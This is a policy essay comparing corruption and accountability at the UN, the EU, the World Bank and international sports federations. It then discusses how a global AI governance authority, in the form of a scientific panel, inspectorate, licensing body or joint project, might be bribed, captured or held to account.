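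A motion to dismiss the Commission failed in January 1999 by 293 votes to 232, far short of the two-thirds it needed. But Santer had to accept an inquiry by five independent experts. On 15 March they reported that Édith Cresson, a commissioner and former French prime minister, had given her dentist a job he was unqualified for. They mainly criticised the Commission for losing control of its administration, and wrote that it was becoming "difficult to find anyone who has even the slightest sense of responsibility". They did not find that any commissioner had personally made money from fraud.

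The largest group in the Parliament then said it would vote to dismiss the Commission, and all 20 commissioners resigned that night. Cresson had refused to resign on her own, which made the others' position worse because the Parliament could not remove only her. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled that she had breached her duties, but let her keep her full pension.

An independent inquiry, a hostile parliament and a deadline had forced out the leaders of a powerful body within three months. No UN inquiry has had that effect. Volcker's investigators criticised Kofi Annan in 2005, but the governments that could have pressed him to leave did not agree that he should. The European Parliament's threat to dismiss a Commission also depends on party politics. In July 2025 a motion of censure against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission failed, with 175 votes in favour and 360 against.

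### Errors, fraud and the prosecutor

The European Court of Auditors estimated that 3.6 per cent of EU budget spending in 2024 broke the rules, down from 5.6 per cent in 2023. It treats any rate above 2 per cent as serious, and it gave an adverse opinion on EU spending for the sixth year running. Critics often cite these error rates as the share of the budget that goes missing.

An error is a payment that the EU should not have made under its own rules. A farmer may measure a field wrongly and claim for 10.4 hectares instead of 10. A city may build a good bridge but choose the contractor without the required competition, in which case much or all of the payment can count as an error. Fraud, unlike error, requires intent. The auditors found 20 cases of suspected fraud among the several hundred payments they checked in their work on 2023 spending.

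The method matters more here than the exact rate. UN agencies mostly count the fraud that somebody reports, which is how UNHCR arrived at losses of 0.016 per cent. The EU's auditors check a random sample of payments, so they also find mistakes that nobody reported. This is partly why the EU publishes a much worse figure than the UN. But even these checks can miss a fraud if its paperwork is perfect.

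The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which opened in June 2021, handles suspected crimes. Its prosecutors work in the participating countries, use national police and bring cases in national courts. At the end of 2024 it had 2,666 active investigations into an estimated €24.8 billion of losses, and it charged suspects in 205 cases that year. More than half of the estimated losses came from evasion of value added tax, mostly by criminal groups trading across borders, so the total is a poor measure of the honesty of EU officials.

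The office can also investigate those officials. In December 2025 Belgian police acting for the office detained Federica Mogherini, a former head of EU foreign policy, over a contract to train diplomats. Investigators suspected that the college she led had received confidential information before bidding for the contract. They released her, and she said she trusted that the inquiry would find the college had acted correctly.

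National politics can still block the prosecutors. In Greece, only parliament can start a criminal case against a minister for acts in office. In June 2025 the European prosecutors sent parliament evidence about two former agriculture ministers in a farm subsidy case. Both men denied wrongdoing, and the governing majority voted for a general inquiry instead of a criminal one.

### Cash in Brussels

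In December 2022 Belgian police found about €1.5 million in cash in Brussels. They arrested Eva Kaili, a Greek vice-president of the European Parliament; her partner Francesco Giorgi, a parliamentary assistant; and Pier Antonio Panzeri, a former member from Italy. Belgian prosecutors suspected that Qatar and Morocco had paid people in the Parliament to defend their interests. Both countries denied it.

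Panzeri admitted his part and agreed in January 2023 to give evidence in return for a lighter sentence that included a year in prison. Kaili has always denied taking bribes. The Parliament removed her as vice-president within days, by 625 votes to 1.

The criminal case has moved far more slowly. The judge leading the investigation withdrew in June 2023 after defence lawyers pointed out that his son was in business with the son of a member of the Parliament whose name had come up in the case. The defendants also challenged how investigators had gathered the evidence. By the end of 2025, three years after the arrests, no trial had begun. That December, the Parliament voted on two Italian members whom prosecutors wanted to investigate. It lifted one member's immunity and refused to lift the other's. Both denied wrongdoing.

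Belgium's intelligence service, with help from other countries, found the alleged scheme after the Parliament's own controls had failed to do so. The Parliament has since made members declare their assets and publish more of their meetings with lobbyists. In 2024 the EU institutions also agreed to create a joint ethics body, but it can only set standards and cannot investigate individuals.

### What the checks rest on

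At the World Bank, votes roughly follow financial contributions. The United States holds about 16 per cent of the votes, and because changing the Bank's charter takes 85 per cent, it can block any change by itself. Every president of the Bank has been an American put forward by the US government. This influence gave the Bank good reason to create a complaints body when Congress wanted one in 1993. At the UN, by contrast, the countries that paid most of the budget lost the 2006 vote on management reform.

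The large shareholders dominate the Bank, so its checks work best on matters they care about and poorly on the shareholders themselves. The pressure over China's ranking came when the Bank wanted money from its members. People who live near a dam the Bank finances have no vote. They can complain to the Inspection Panel, which exists because campaigners found allies in the US Congress, and the United States is the Bank's largest shareholder.

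The EU's checks depend on courts and police that its members share. Senegal would not extradite Papa Massata Diack to France, and Benon Sevan avoided an American trial by staying in Cyprus. Between EU members, however, a judge in one country can normally have a suspect arrested in another and handed over, because the members have agreed to trust each other's courts. They could agree to this partly because they are fairly similar, since a country must be a democracy with independent courts before it can join.

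Even among these states, trust sometimes fails. Viktor Orbán's government kept Hungary out of the European Public Prosecutor's Office. Poland's government weakened the independence of its judges, and in October 2021 the Court of Justice fined it €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary chamber that the Court had ordered it to suspend. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU funding.

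That penalty would be hard to copy worldwide. The EU is a regional body with about one in eighteen of the world's people, and it could collect the fine easily because Poland was receiving far more from the EU budget than it paid in. The UN has no comparable payments to withhold from the United States, one of its main funders.

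## How the United Nations and the sports federations compare on corruption

Unlike the EU, neither the UN nor world sport has its own public prosecutors or a parliament that can dismiss its leaders. Outsiders exposed most of the known corruption in both, and national courts imposed most of the serious punishments. The corruption in the two differed mainly in what people paid for and who received the money.

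| | United Nations | Sports federations and the IOC |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty organisation with immunity | Private associations, mostly under Swiss law, without immunity |
| Source of money | Member governments; fees at UNOPS; Iraqi oil in Oil-for-Food | Broadcasters and sponsors; in weightlifting, also members' fees and doping fines |
| Voting rule | One vote per state in the General Assembly; five vetoes in the Security Council | One vote per national body in FIFA and weightlifting; one per individual member in the IOC |
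| What was for sale | Cheap oil, supply contracts, loans, an Assembly president's support | Television rights, votes on hosts and presidents, silence about doping |
| Who exposed it | Journalists, American prosecutors, investigators with access to Iraqi files | Journalists, informants, police, investigators whom the bodies hired |
| Who punished it | National courts, chiefly American; the UN itself, by dismissal and fines | American, French and Brazilian courts; ethics committees and the Court of Arbitration for Sport |
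| What changed | An Ethics Office, wider financial disclosure, an advisory audit committee | Term limits, published pay, new ways to choose hosts, a separate integrity unit in athletics |

### What there was to sell

A sports official often controls something that buyers can't get elsewhere. There is only one Copa América, so South American officials could sell the television rights cheaply in return for a share of what the buyer saved. About a hundred IOC members chose the host of the Olympics, an event worth billions of dollars.

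UN officials seldom have anything so valuable to give away. Bribes usually come from companies that want contracts, as with the purchasing officers Alexander Yakovlev and Sanjaya Bahel. Oil-for-Food was unusual because it created large discounts on oil. But Iraq chose who could buy the oil, so most of the illicit payments went to the Iraqi government, not to UN staff.

In sport, by contrast, the money went to the people in charge. Most members of FIFA's executive committee faced American charges or FIFA's own penalties after the 2015 scandal, according to *Anti-bribery and Corruption Policies in International Sports Governing Bodies* (2021), a survey of federations' rules. A French court convicted the former president of world athletics. No inquiry has shown that a UN Secretary-General took a bribe, although Iraq tried to bribe one.

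Sport has the worse record on personal enrichment by top officials. Prosecutors could search FIFA more easily than the UN, which may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the Volcker inquiry had more than 75 staff and examined Kofi Annan closely.

### Why the sums do not give a ranking

The known sums measure different things, as three cases show:

| | Sum | Set against | Share |
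|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments to Iraq under Oil-for-Food | $1.8 billion | $64 billion of oil sales | 2.8% |
| Favours to Vitaly Vanshelboim of UNOPS | $3.1 million | $62.1 million in loans and a grant | 5% |
| Weightlifting's unexplained cash | $10.4 million | $27.9 million of available cash | 37% |

The first sum went to a government. The second is the UN's valuation of what one official received, part of which he disputes. The third is money that went missing, some of which may have paid for legitimate expenses.

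The shares also depend on the total they are measured against. Vanshelboim's favours equal 5 per cent of the deals he arranged but less than 1 per cent of UNOPS's reserves in 2021. The weightlifting comparison covers only cash, which was the easiest money to steal.

Football has no suitable turnover figure to compare the alleged bribes with. American prosecutors alleged more than $200 million in bribes and kickbacks over 24 years, or about $8 million a year. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of FIFA's yearly income in its latest four-year cycle, but FIFA earned much less during most of the period. Many of the television contracts also belonged to regional confederations, whose income is separate.

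Even a perfect count of bribes would miss much of the damage. An official who takes $10,000 to approve a bad contract may cost the organisation $1 million. Cholera in Haiti killed about 10,000 people, but a ranking by bribes would omit it because no bribe was involved.

### Where the $1 billion figure comes from

The campaign group Play the Game wrote in August 2026 that sports governing bodies had received an estimated total of $1 billion or more in bribes during the 2010s. Its web page *The problem* puts the amount at about $1.1 billion and credits a 2019 work by the French economist Wladimir Andreff.

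Play the Game's *ClearingSport concept note* (2025) has the fullest reference. It cites the second volume of Andreff's book without a page number, though it gives one for a match-fixing estimate from the same volume. The note warns that it is not a scientific study.

The abstract of Andreff's book *An Economic Roadmap to the Dark Side of Sport* describes it as a survey of "facts and cases". Andreff's 2021 lecture slides, *Corruption in sport from an economist standpoint*, cover the scandals at the IOC, FIFA and the athletics federation but don't add up the bribes. The slides do give worldwide totals for match-fixing of about €21 billion a year, which Andreff calls a "guesstimate". Play the Game's references therefore lead back to a named economist, but they don't explain which cases the $1.1 billion includes or whether it allows for undiscovered bribes.

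There are several reasons for caution. The book came out in 2019, before the decade was over. The largest known set of cases, the American prosecutions in football, covers about $200 million, and much of that dates from before 2010. According to a timeline by Play the Game, former directors of ISL, a sports marketing company, confirmed in a Swiss court in March 2008 that about $100 million in bribes had gone to FIFA and other sports officials, so those payments also predate 2010.

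The alleged payments over Rio and Tokyo and the proven ones in athletics total less than $10 million. Even with all the money in the football cases brought in the United States, the total is only about a fifth of Andreff's $1.1 billion. The rest would have to come from less famous cases or from an estimate of hidden bribes. Such an estimate could be right, since most bribery probably stays secret, but readers would need to know how Andreff made it.

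Play the Game's concept note is also imprecise about a related figure. It reports that FIFA executives received $150 million for the rights to FIFA tournaments, but prosecutors had alleged that amount in bribes over 24 years, and many of the tournaments belonged to the confederations. Saying that governing bodies "received" the bribes is also misleading, because individual officials received them and the bodies usually lost money.

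If the $1.1 billion is correct, it comes to $110 million a year. Transparency International's *Global Corruption Report* (2016) put sport's annual revenue above $145 billion, which would make the bribes less than 0.08 per cent of that. World Soccer Talk's *Wages of sin return to haunt sports barons* (2015), a report from the news agency AFP, put the size of the industry at up to $700 billion, which would lower the share to about 0.016 per cent. Neither percentage is a good measure of corruption in the federations, because most of that money goes to clubs, leagues and companies that federation officials don't control.

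### Good rules and bad conduct

Bribes are hard to count, so some researchers examine rules instead. The *Sports Governance Observer*, an index that Play the Game published in 2015, scored 35 Olympic federations on matters such as transparency and internal checks. FIFA came second, although Swiss police arrested FIFA officials in Zurich that same year.

The ranking was less absurd than it looks, because the index measured FIFA's rules and structures, and it had an ethics committee strong enough to ban FIFA's president that December. But an index can't easily measure whether leaders will let such a committee keep working. FIFA's council replaced both heads of the ethics committee in 2017.

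Scandals can also improve a federation's score by prompting reforms. The IOC adopted 50 after the Salt Lake City scandal, and FIFA passed its own package after the arrests. A federation with few written rules may be corrupt, or it may never have had a crisis that forced it to write more. A 2019 edition of the *Observer* covered only six federations, so it could not update the ranking of all 35.

*Anti-bribery and Corruption Policies in International Sports Governing Bodies* focuses more narrowly on bribery. Researchers at the University of Portsmouth downloaded the public documents of 22 large sports bodies in May 2017 and again in December 2020. They checked how each body defined bribery, what gifts it allowed, how people could report wrongdoing, and who could investigate and punish it.

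| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies with some anti-bribery policy | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Bodies with a separate policy on the subject | 8 of 22 | 9 of 22 |

None of the organizations was strong in every area. In 2017 the tennis federation's policy banned small payments to speed up routine services but also listed conditions under which it would permit them. FIFA's documents mentioned a whistleblower hotline, but the researchers couldn't find a link to it on FIFA's website. They eventually found a hotline link on the IOC's website.

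Enforcement was the weakest part in both years. Few ethics committees could start an investigation themselves, and even fewer could impose a penalty. At the motor-sport federation, the ethics committee reported to the president, who decided whether to act.

The survey singled out FIFA and the tennis federation for their progress by 2020. Six years later FIFA's internal checks did little to stop Gianni Infantino's $20 billion plan. The survey covered only published documents and did not try to measure how much bribery took place, so it could not have predicted this and can't show whether the new policies reduced bribery.

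The UN has the same gap between rules and conduct. It required senior officials to disclose their finances long before 2006, but nobody noticed when Tun Myat failed to file his forms for five years. UNOPS had a committee to review its investments, but Vanshelboim supervised most of the committee's members.

Written rules may be especially weak where an organisation's members are corrupt. In *The Dark Side of Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2019) found that countries whose fellow members in international organisations were more corrupt tended to be more corrupt themselves, even when the organisations had formal mandates to promote good governance. Hafner-Burton and Schneider argue that leaders learn from their peers that corruption pays, and that corrupt governments are unlikely to punish one another.

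Their study concerns corruption in national governments, so it doesn't show that the organisations' own staff take more bribes. Corrupt countries may also choose to join the same organisations. But the argument fits weightlifting, where delegates who had sold their votes were supposed to hold Tamás Aján to account.

### Private status and monopoly income

One explanation for sport's poor record is that federations are private monopolies with large incomes. Roger Pielke argues that they have escaped the standards that apply to governments and businesses because they are neither. Harris reports in *What makes sports bodies like FIFA "fertile for corruption"?* that Pielke found corruption accusations against six sports bodies and blamed the combination of big money and underdeveloped governance.

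Philippou, in *Towards a unified framework for anti-bribery in sport governance*, draws on a well-known formula by the economist Robert Klitgaard:

Corruption = economic rent + discretionary powers − accountability

Economic rent here means the extra profit a monopoly can earn because buyers cannot go elsewhere. Discretion is an official's power to decide who benefits. The terms have no agreed units, so nobody can calculate a score from the formula, but it is a useful list of things to look for.

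FIFA fits it well because the World Cup has no substitute, FIFA's officials had wide freedom to make deals, and sponsors and members rarely punished them. The Copa América schemes were worthwhile only because the rights were worth more than the confederation charged for them.

Weightlifting fits less well, because Aján's federation had only about $2.5 million a year in cash and depended on the IOC for its place in the Olympics. Earlier research cited in the 2021 survey found that corruption affected only sports that could generate high incomes, but this federation's problem was Aján's control over cash, votes and doping cases. In the formula's terms, it had little rent but a great deal of discretion.

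Public bodies can also create rents. The official price of Iraqi oil was low, so whoever was allowed to buy it made a profit. This led to bribes, even though the UN is a public body and wasn't selling the oil. The low price and Iraq's freedom to choose its customers explain the bribes better than the UN's legal form does.

Private status matters for reform. Before 2015 no government had a duty to supervise FIFA, and Swiss law left some kinds of private bribery legal. Governments always watched the UN, although several preferred not to act in the Oil-for-Food programme.

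### One member, one vote

Another explanation is that when every member has an equal vote, small members are cheap to win over. FIFA spends less than 6 per cent of its revenue on payments to enough associations to decide an election. In weightlifting, Aján's brokers bought votes for $5,000 to $30,000.

The UN General Assembly also gives each member one vote, but it doesn't have the same kind of patronage. A Secretary-General who wants a second term needs the Security Council's recommendation first, and has no money to distribute to the 193 member governments. Equal votes seem most dangerous when the person seeking re-election controls a large fund.

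Money may still help a government win votes in the Assembly. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) found that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to win a temporary seat on the Council. Winning a seat requires two-thirds of the Assembly's votes. The link with aid could reflect patronage, but generous donors may also have larger diplomatic services or be more popular for other reasons.

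The best evidence against this explanation is that people also buy votes in bodies with other voting rules. IOC members sat as individuals, yet Salt Lake City's bid spent about $29,000 on each of 14 members. If Sérgio Cabral's testimony is true, Rio paid up to $300,000 a vote. FIFA moved the choice of World Cup hosts from a small committee to its full congress partly because the committee was easy to corrupt, so in that case more equal voting was meant to reduce corruption.

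Governments can also buy votes in the Security Council, although its members have very unequal power. By one measure, each permanent member holds 19.6 per cent of the total voting power and each temporary member less than 0.2 per cent. A temporary member's vote can still be worth paying for because a resolution needs nine votes, which means even the United States must find support outside the five permanent members.

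Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, studied American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They found that while a country held a temporary seat, its aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent and its aid from UN agencies by 8 per cent.

Kuziemko and Werker's main evidence against innocent explanations for the extra aid is its timing. Aid rose in the year of the election, stayed high for the two-year term and fell back almost as soon as the country left. If a seat had only drawn attention to a country's poverty, aid would probably have stayed high for longer, because the country was still poor. Temporary members also can't serve two terms in a row, so they must leave however prominent they are. This makes it less likely that aid rose and fell with a country's prominence.

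The increase was also larger in years with a major international event, when a vote was worth more. Global Policy Forum republished a report that American aid to some members rose by as much as 170 per cent in a crisis. Scores of other factors also affect aid, an objection included in the report, but they could explain the pattern only if they appeared and disappeared with membership of the Council.

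UNICEF, the UN children's agency, accounted for most of the increase in UN aid. The United States has long had great influence over UNICEF, so American officials may have used it to reward other countries for their votes.

Later research makes it more likely that favours are being traded. According to Misum, a research centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, the benefit goes mainly to countries that always vote with the United States while on the Council. The United States has also used punishment, cutting aid to Yemen after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

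*Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which covers Council votes from 1960 to 2015, found that the form of payment depended on the country. American allies received more aid directly, while countries that American voters viewed with suspicion received favours through IMF loans, which the public was less likely to notice.

None of these studies observed a deal, and the money went to governments rather than to individual diplomats. What they found is therefore closer to political bias than to corruption for private gain. But the same motive is found in sport, and here it appears in the Security Council, where five members have a veto.

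### Immunity

Immunity is the most obvious legal difference between the UN and the federations. A simple model of crime, which Andreff applies to sport, shows how it might encourage corruption. An official who cares only about money takes a bribe if

(1 − p)G − C − pS > 0

Here G is the gain, C is the cost of arranging the deal, p is the chance of being caught and punished, and S is what the punishment costs the official. Suppose the bribe is $1 million and arranging it costs $50,000. If prison and disgrace would cost the official the equivalent of $3 million, bribery stops being profitable once the chance of punishment reaches about 24 per cent. If immunity rules out prison and the worst penalty is losing a job worth $600,000, bribery remains profitable until that chance reaches about 59 per cent.

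Most people also have a conscience, so the economist Gary Becker, whose work underlies the model, added a term for the discomfort of breaking one's own moral rules. Until late 2002, diplomats in New York could ignore parking fines because of their immunity, which provided a rare chance to see how much conscience restrains people when they are almost certain not to be punished.

*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) reports that diplomats left more than 150,000 parking tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million, between November 1997 and November 2002. Kuwait's diplomats averaged almost 250 unpaid tickets each per year, while those from Norway, Sweden and several other countries had none. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption generally had more unpaid tickets.

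Then the city gained the power to remove diplomatic plates from cars with more than three unpaid tickets, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98 per cent. Norms therefore mattered a great deal when there was no penalty, but a modest, reliable penalty changed nearly everyone's behaviour.

A new penalty would probably have less effect on bribery than on illegal parking, because a traffic officer can see the car, whereas both sides of a bribe try to hide it. The drivers also worked for national missions rather than for the UN. Still, the city got its result by withdrawing a privilege that diplomats valued, without abolishing immunity or having to try them in court.

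Andreff suggests something similar for sports leaders, who would receive part of their pay only after leaving office. In his example, a president would get €360,000 at the end of a four-year term and another €360,000 four years later, provided nobody had discovered any corruption. The UN has some leverage of this kind over Vanshelboim because it is withholding paperwork he needs to draw his pension.

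Football is the clearest evidence that immunity is not the main cause of corruption. FIFA's officials never had immunity, yet the bribery that American prosecutors described went on for 24 years. The officials could in principle have been prosecuted, but no prosecutor with enough power had tried, so p in the model stayed low.

Immunity also gives corrupt UN officials only limited protection. For most staff it covers only official acts, and the UN can waive it, as Annan did for Yakovlev. Papa Massata Diack had no immunity, yet he and Benon Sevan both stayed out of reach because their home countries would not extradite them.

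Immunity protects the organisation itself much more strongly. American courts could convict the man who bribed John Ashe, but they could not hear the claims of Haiti's cholera victims against the UN. Removing immunity might therefore do more to help people harmed by the UN's negligence than to reduce bribery. FIFA can be sued and prosecuted, yet its members re-elected Sepp Blatter two days after the arrests.

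## Whether a global authority over AI could be held to account

The threat of prosecution did not by itself make FIFA accountable. Accountability also requires someone who has power over the leaders and cares how they behave. In a democracy voters do this, but Robert Dahl doubted that they ever could in an international body. If he was right, an authority over AI would need some other kind of check.

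### Dahl's doubt

Dahl concluded in *Can international organizations be democratic?* that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He argued that citizens already find it very hard to control their own country's major decisions on foreign affairs, and he saw no grounds for thinking they could gain even that much influence over a system shared with the citizens of many other countries. An authority over AI would be even harder for citizens to control, because judging whether a model is safe may depend on test results that few people can interpret and that the authority has to keep secret.

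It's also unclear what a democratic vote would look like. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (1999), by an economist, points out that the members of international bodies differ vastly in population and are usually not all democracies. If an AI authority gave each country one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would count for roughly 145,000 times as much as a citizen of India. If votes followed population instead, the Chinese government, which its citizens did not elect, would cast about 17 per cent of them.

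Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, objects to comparing international bodies with an ideal democracy that doesn't exist. Even in national democracies, parliaments let expert agencies decide which medicines are safe, because few voters have the time or knowledge to do it. Moravcsik thinks an international body deserves the benefit of the doubt if it performs about as well as the national systems it partly replaces. He found that the European Union passed this test, but warned against assuming that other bodies would.

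A medicines agency is a fair comparison for a body that tests AI models. But the agency works under a law that a single parliament can amend, whereas changing a treaty usually takes the agreement of many governments. Moravcsik's argument is therefore a good reason to let experts make technical judgements, but it doesn't explain who would correct the experts when they are wrong. Nobody expects a global AI authority to have an elected parliament like the EU's.

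### A standard short of democracy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, agree that global democracy is out of reach, since there is no worldwide public that debates common problems. They ask instead when an institution has the right to rule, meaning that people have reason to respect its rules even when they dislike a particular one. Their standard has four main parts:

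- **Consent.** Democracies that respect their citizens' rights should keep agreeing to the institution. If they don't, there is a strong presumption that it is illegitimate.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It must not persist in violating basic human rights, such as physical security.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide something that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
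- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must not differ grossly from its own procedures and goals.

Buchanan and Keohane don't treat the last three standards as strict requirements. The more of them an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, and it may keep some legitimacy despite a serious failing if the alternative is bad enough. They also want outsiders to have enough information to judge the institution and to challenge its choice of whom it answers to. In their view, the World Bank was highly accountable, but mostly to its biggest donors.

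Buchanan and Keohane give no moral weight to the consent of governments that violate their citizens' rights, because requiring every state's agreement would give tyrannies a veto. On that view, China's consent would add little to an AI authority's legitimacy. But an authority without China could not restrain one of the two leading AI countries, so it would do badly on comparative benefit.

An American refusal to join would count against the authority's legitimacy, since the United States is a democracy, but would not be decisive. Buchanan and Keohane accept that a few democracies may stay out of a legitimate institution. They add that a body set up to prevent unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war objected to it. A government that refuses limits on its own AI laboratories might be in a similar position if those laboratories are dangerous enough,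 but governments disagree about how dangerous they are.

Oil-for-Food is Buchanan and Keohane's main example of failed integrity, because neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own procedures. The UN failed the same test in Haiti, where it had agreed to set up a claims commission but never did. These failures are a reason not to give the UN strong powers over AI without new safeguards, but they don't rule out every UN role, because the standard is comparative and a panel of scientists needs less trust than an inspectorate.

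The demand for information is the hardest to apply. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, which gives the buyer good reason to suspect that the car is bad. An AI authority would sometimes have honest reasons for secrecy, because publishing how a model had helped to design a pathogen could cause the harm the authority was meant to prevent. But a dishonest director could give the same reasons for hiding a bribe. One remedy would be a separate group of reviewers, from several countries, who could read everything and publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. Someone who wanted to hide a finding would then have to corrupt both the authority and the reviewers.

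### Which organisations perform well

Ranjit Lall, a political scientist at Oxford, argues in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) that governments using international organisations for narrow national ends are a bigger obstacle than self-serving officials who escape control, whom critics often blame. He compares the World Food Programme with the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Both work on food security, have nearly every state as a member and have similar governing boards, and each employed about 4,000 people. Yet among 50 organisations that donor governments rated, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest score and the FAO the fifth-lowest.

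Lall attributes such gaps to how far staff can choose problems and solutions without government interference. Formal rules do not guarantee this freedom, because powerful states can get around them. Lall thinks this freedom comes from having outside partners who will defend it and from doing work that governments find hard to follow.

The Oil-for-Food record partly supports him. Governments on the Security Council protected smugglers who were useful to them, and no UN official could have stopped that. But Benon Sevan and Vitaly Vanshelboim had a great deal of freedom, and used it to hide favours they received. An AI inspectorate would need to be free to decide which laboratory to visit, but not to audit itself.

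The evidence on autonomy also has limits. Lall's measure relies on a survey of the organisations' own officials, who may feel freer when their organisation is doing well. A 2024 review of *Making International Institutions Work*, the book in which Lall developed the argument, notes that organisations with similar autonomy can perform very differently, and suggests that some bureaucracies are more ambitious or better at defending themselves.

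More accountability does not seem to make organisations less effective. In *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), Lall scored 54 institutions on accountability mechanisms such as complaints procedures, independent evaluation and disclosure rules. Holding autonomy constant, a typical increase in the score was associated with a move from the middle of the performance ranking to about the 60th percentile. Autonomy was more strongly associated with performance. In the chapter *Effective but Unaccountable?*, Lall explains that accountability and effectiveness can coexist because these mechanisms mainly give power to people outside government, who can expose mistakes without making it easier for ministers to interfere.

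Lall's *Making Global Governance Accountable* (2025) followed 52 institutions from 1960 to 2018 and found that accountability reforms were more common where more international campaign groups worked on an institution's policy area. By 2018 more than 400 such groups worked on economic development, but fewer than 20 worked on competition policy. Groups based in an institution's five largest member economies accounted for about half of this relationship. Campaigners secured the World Bank's Inspection Panel, for example, by persuading the United States, Japan and western European governments to threaten the Bank's funding.

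The pressure worked best where governments could not easily see what staff were doing, as with loans or relief work in distant places. A delegate to the World Trade Organization told Lall that the organization did not need an inspection panel because its staff worked in Geneva, "right in front of our eyes".

This makes it hard to predict what would happen to an AI inspectorate. Lall treats compliance monitoring as a task that governments can easily observe, partly because they often supply the information themselves. But inspectors inside a private laboratory would see things their own governments could not, and Lall accepts that monitoring under some security agreements is too complex for states to oversee. The 52 institutions he studied include no nuclear or chemical weapons inspectorate, so his evidence leaves out the closest precedents.

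### What each kind of AI authority would have to sell

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four possible bodies: a scientific commission, a standards organisation, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. It also lists functions these or other bodies might perform, including issuing licences and controlling chips. Its table of the main challenges mentions politicisation, access to models and the difficulty of getting countries to join, but not bribery.

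The designs differ greatly in what a corrupt official could offer:

| Design | Main power | What someone might buy or capture |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Describes risks | A milder finding, or a seat |
| Standards and inspection body | Writes tests and may check laboratories | An easy test, a buried finding, a rival's secrets |
| Licensing authority | Permits or forbids training or release | A licence, or a delay for a rival |
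| Joint project | Builds or holds advanced models | Chip contracts, early access, a copy of a model |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* leaves open whether governments should create new bodies or adapt old ones. That choice would determine much of the law on holding such a body to account. A body inside the UN would have immunity under the 1946 Convention, and probably the UN's auditors and staff tribunals. The founders of a separate body could write their own rules, for example by requiring it to waive an official's immunity if there was credible evidence of a bribe. But they would have to negotiate those rules with governments that might want to protect their own nationals.

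#### A scientific panel

The proposed commission would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the UN's AI panel now does much of the work the commission would do. Governments have more reason to place a friendly expert on such a panel than to bribe one, and Ukraine suspected Russia of nominating a friendly expert.

A captured seat on the UN panel would do little damage. One of the 40 members might soften a paragraph, but other scientists could read the report and say it was wrong. The panel is the easiest of the four designs to hold to account, mainly because it has so little power.

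#### Standards and inspection

The standards organisation would set safety rules, help countries to apply them, and possibly check compliance. Existing bodies that serve as models include the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes adequate monitoring of compliance across major geopolitical divides as highly difficult, though the great powers may share an interest in safety. In November 2026 António Guterres asked for common ways to verify risks, which points towards a body of this kind.

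An inspector could take money to overlook a violation, or give in to pressure from home. Sending inspectors in pairs would reduce this risk. Suppose 3 of 30 inspectors are corrupt. If one inspector, chosen at random, visits each site, each visit has a 10 per cent chance of being worthless. If two go, also chosen at random, and each can report separately, the visit is worthless only if both are corrupt. The chance of that is 3/30 × 2/29, or about 0.7 per cent. This calculation assumes that inspectors become corrupt independently, which may not hold for two from the same country, because a government can put pressure on all its nationals at once. The two should therefore come from rival countries.

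Falling training costs would strain any such system. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes $100 million of computing to train today would take $1 million in four years. Many more companies could then build one, and the authority would have to hire inspectors quickly and vet them less carefully.

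#### A licensing authority

A licence would be worth far more than a good test result. A company that expects to earn $12 billion a year from a new model would lose $1 billion in revenue for each month of delay. If it paid five officials $10 million each to approve the model a month early, the bribes would come to 5 per cent of the revenue it gained. By comparison, Rio de Janeiro allegedly bought votes for its Olympic bid for up to $300,000 each. A rival company might pay just as much to delay the approval.

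Published reasons and a right of appeal to outside judges would make such favours harder to hide. The Seabed Disputes Chamber shows that such appeals can work. About a month after a contractor sued, it ordered the Seabed Authority to treat the contractor fairly. But a company would not challenge a licence that officials had wrongly granted it, so other governments and people at risk from the model would also need the right to sue.

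Another possibility is to certify countries rather than companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which Lall co-wrote, proposes this and calls it "jurisdictional certification". The authority would make far fewer decisions that needed supervising, but each would affect a whole national industry, so the pressure on it would come from governments. No money would need to change hands, as with China's score in the World Bank's business rankings.

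#### A joint project

Governments could also build advanced AI together, or share it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a safety project and an access partnership. The safety project would give leading researchers computing power and access to models, much as the CERN laboratory brings physicists together. The access partnership would resemble Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and might develop frontier models itself. One precedent for the partnership is the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946.

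Purchasing would be the obvious target for corruption. If a project spent $20 billion on chips and officials took 1 per cent, they would collect $200 million, about as much as American prosecutors alleged football officials had taken over 24 years. Ordinary audits and open tenders can limit this, although they failed to catch much of the corruption at the UN.

Theft of a model would be worse than an inflated invoice. An official could copy the model's files and leave the originals in place, so the project might not notice for months. A trial could punish the thief but could not recover every copy. Preventing theft would therefore matter more to a body that held such files than holding officials to account for it.

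### Power that nobody could take back

A strong authority might also become impossible to correct. Moravcsik describes libertarians who value democracy mainly as protection against officials, whom they suspect of being meddlesome at best and corrupt at worst. That suspicion is more justified for AI than for most subjects. The Seabed Authority's members could vote Michael Lodge out, and Tamás Aján eventually had to resign. But if one body held the only models capable of running cyberattacks or designing weapons, its leaders might be able to resist removal, or a government might seize the body and use the models itself.

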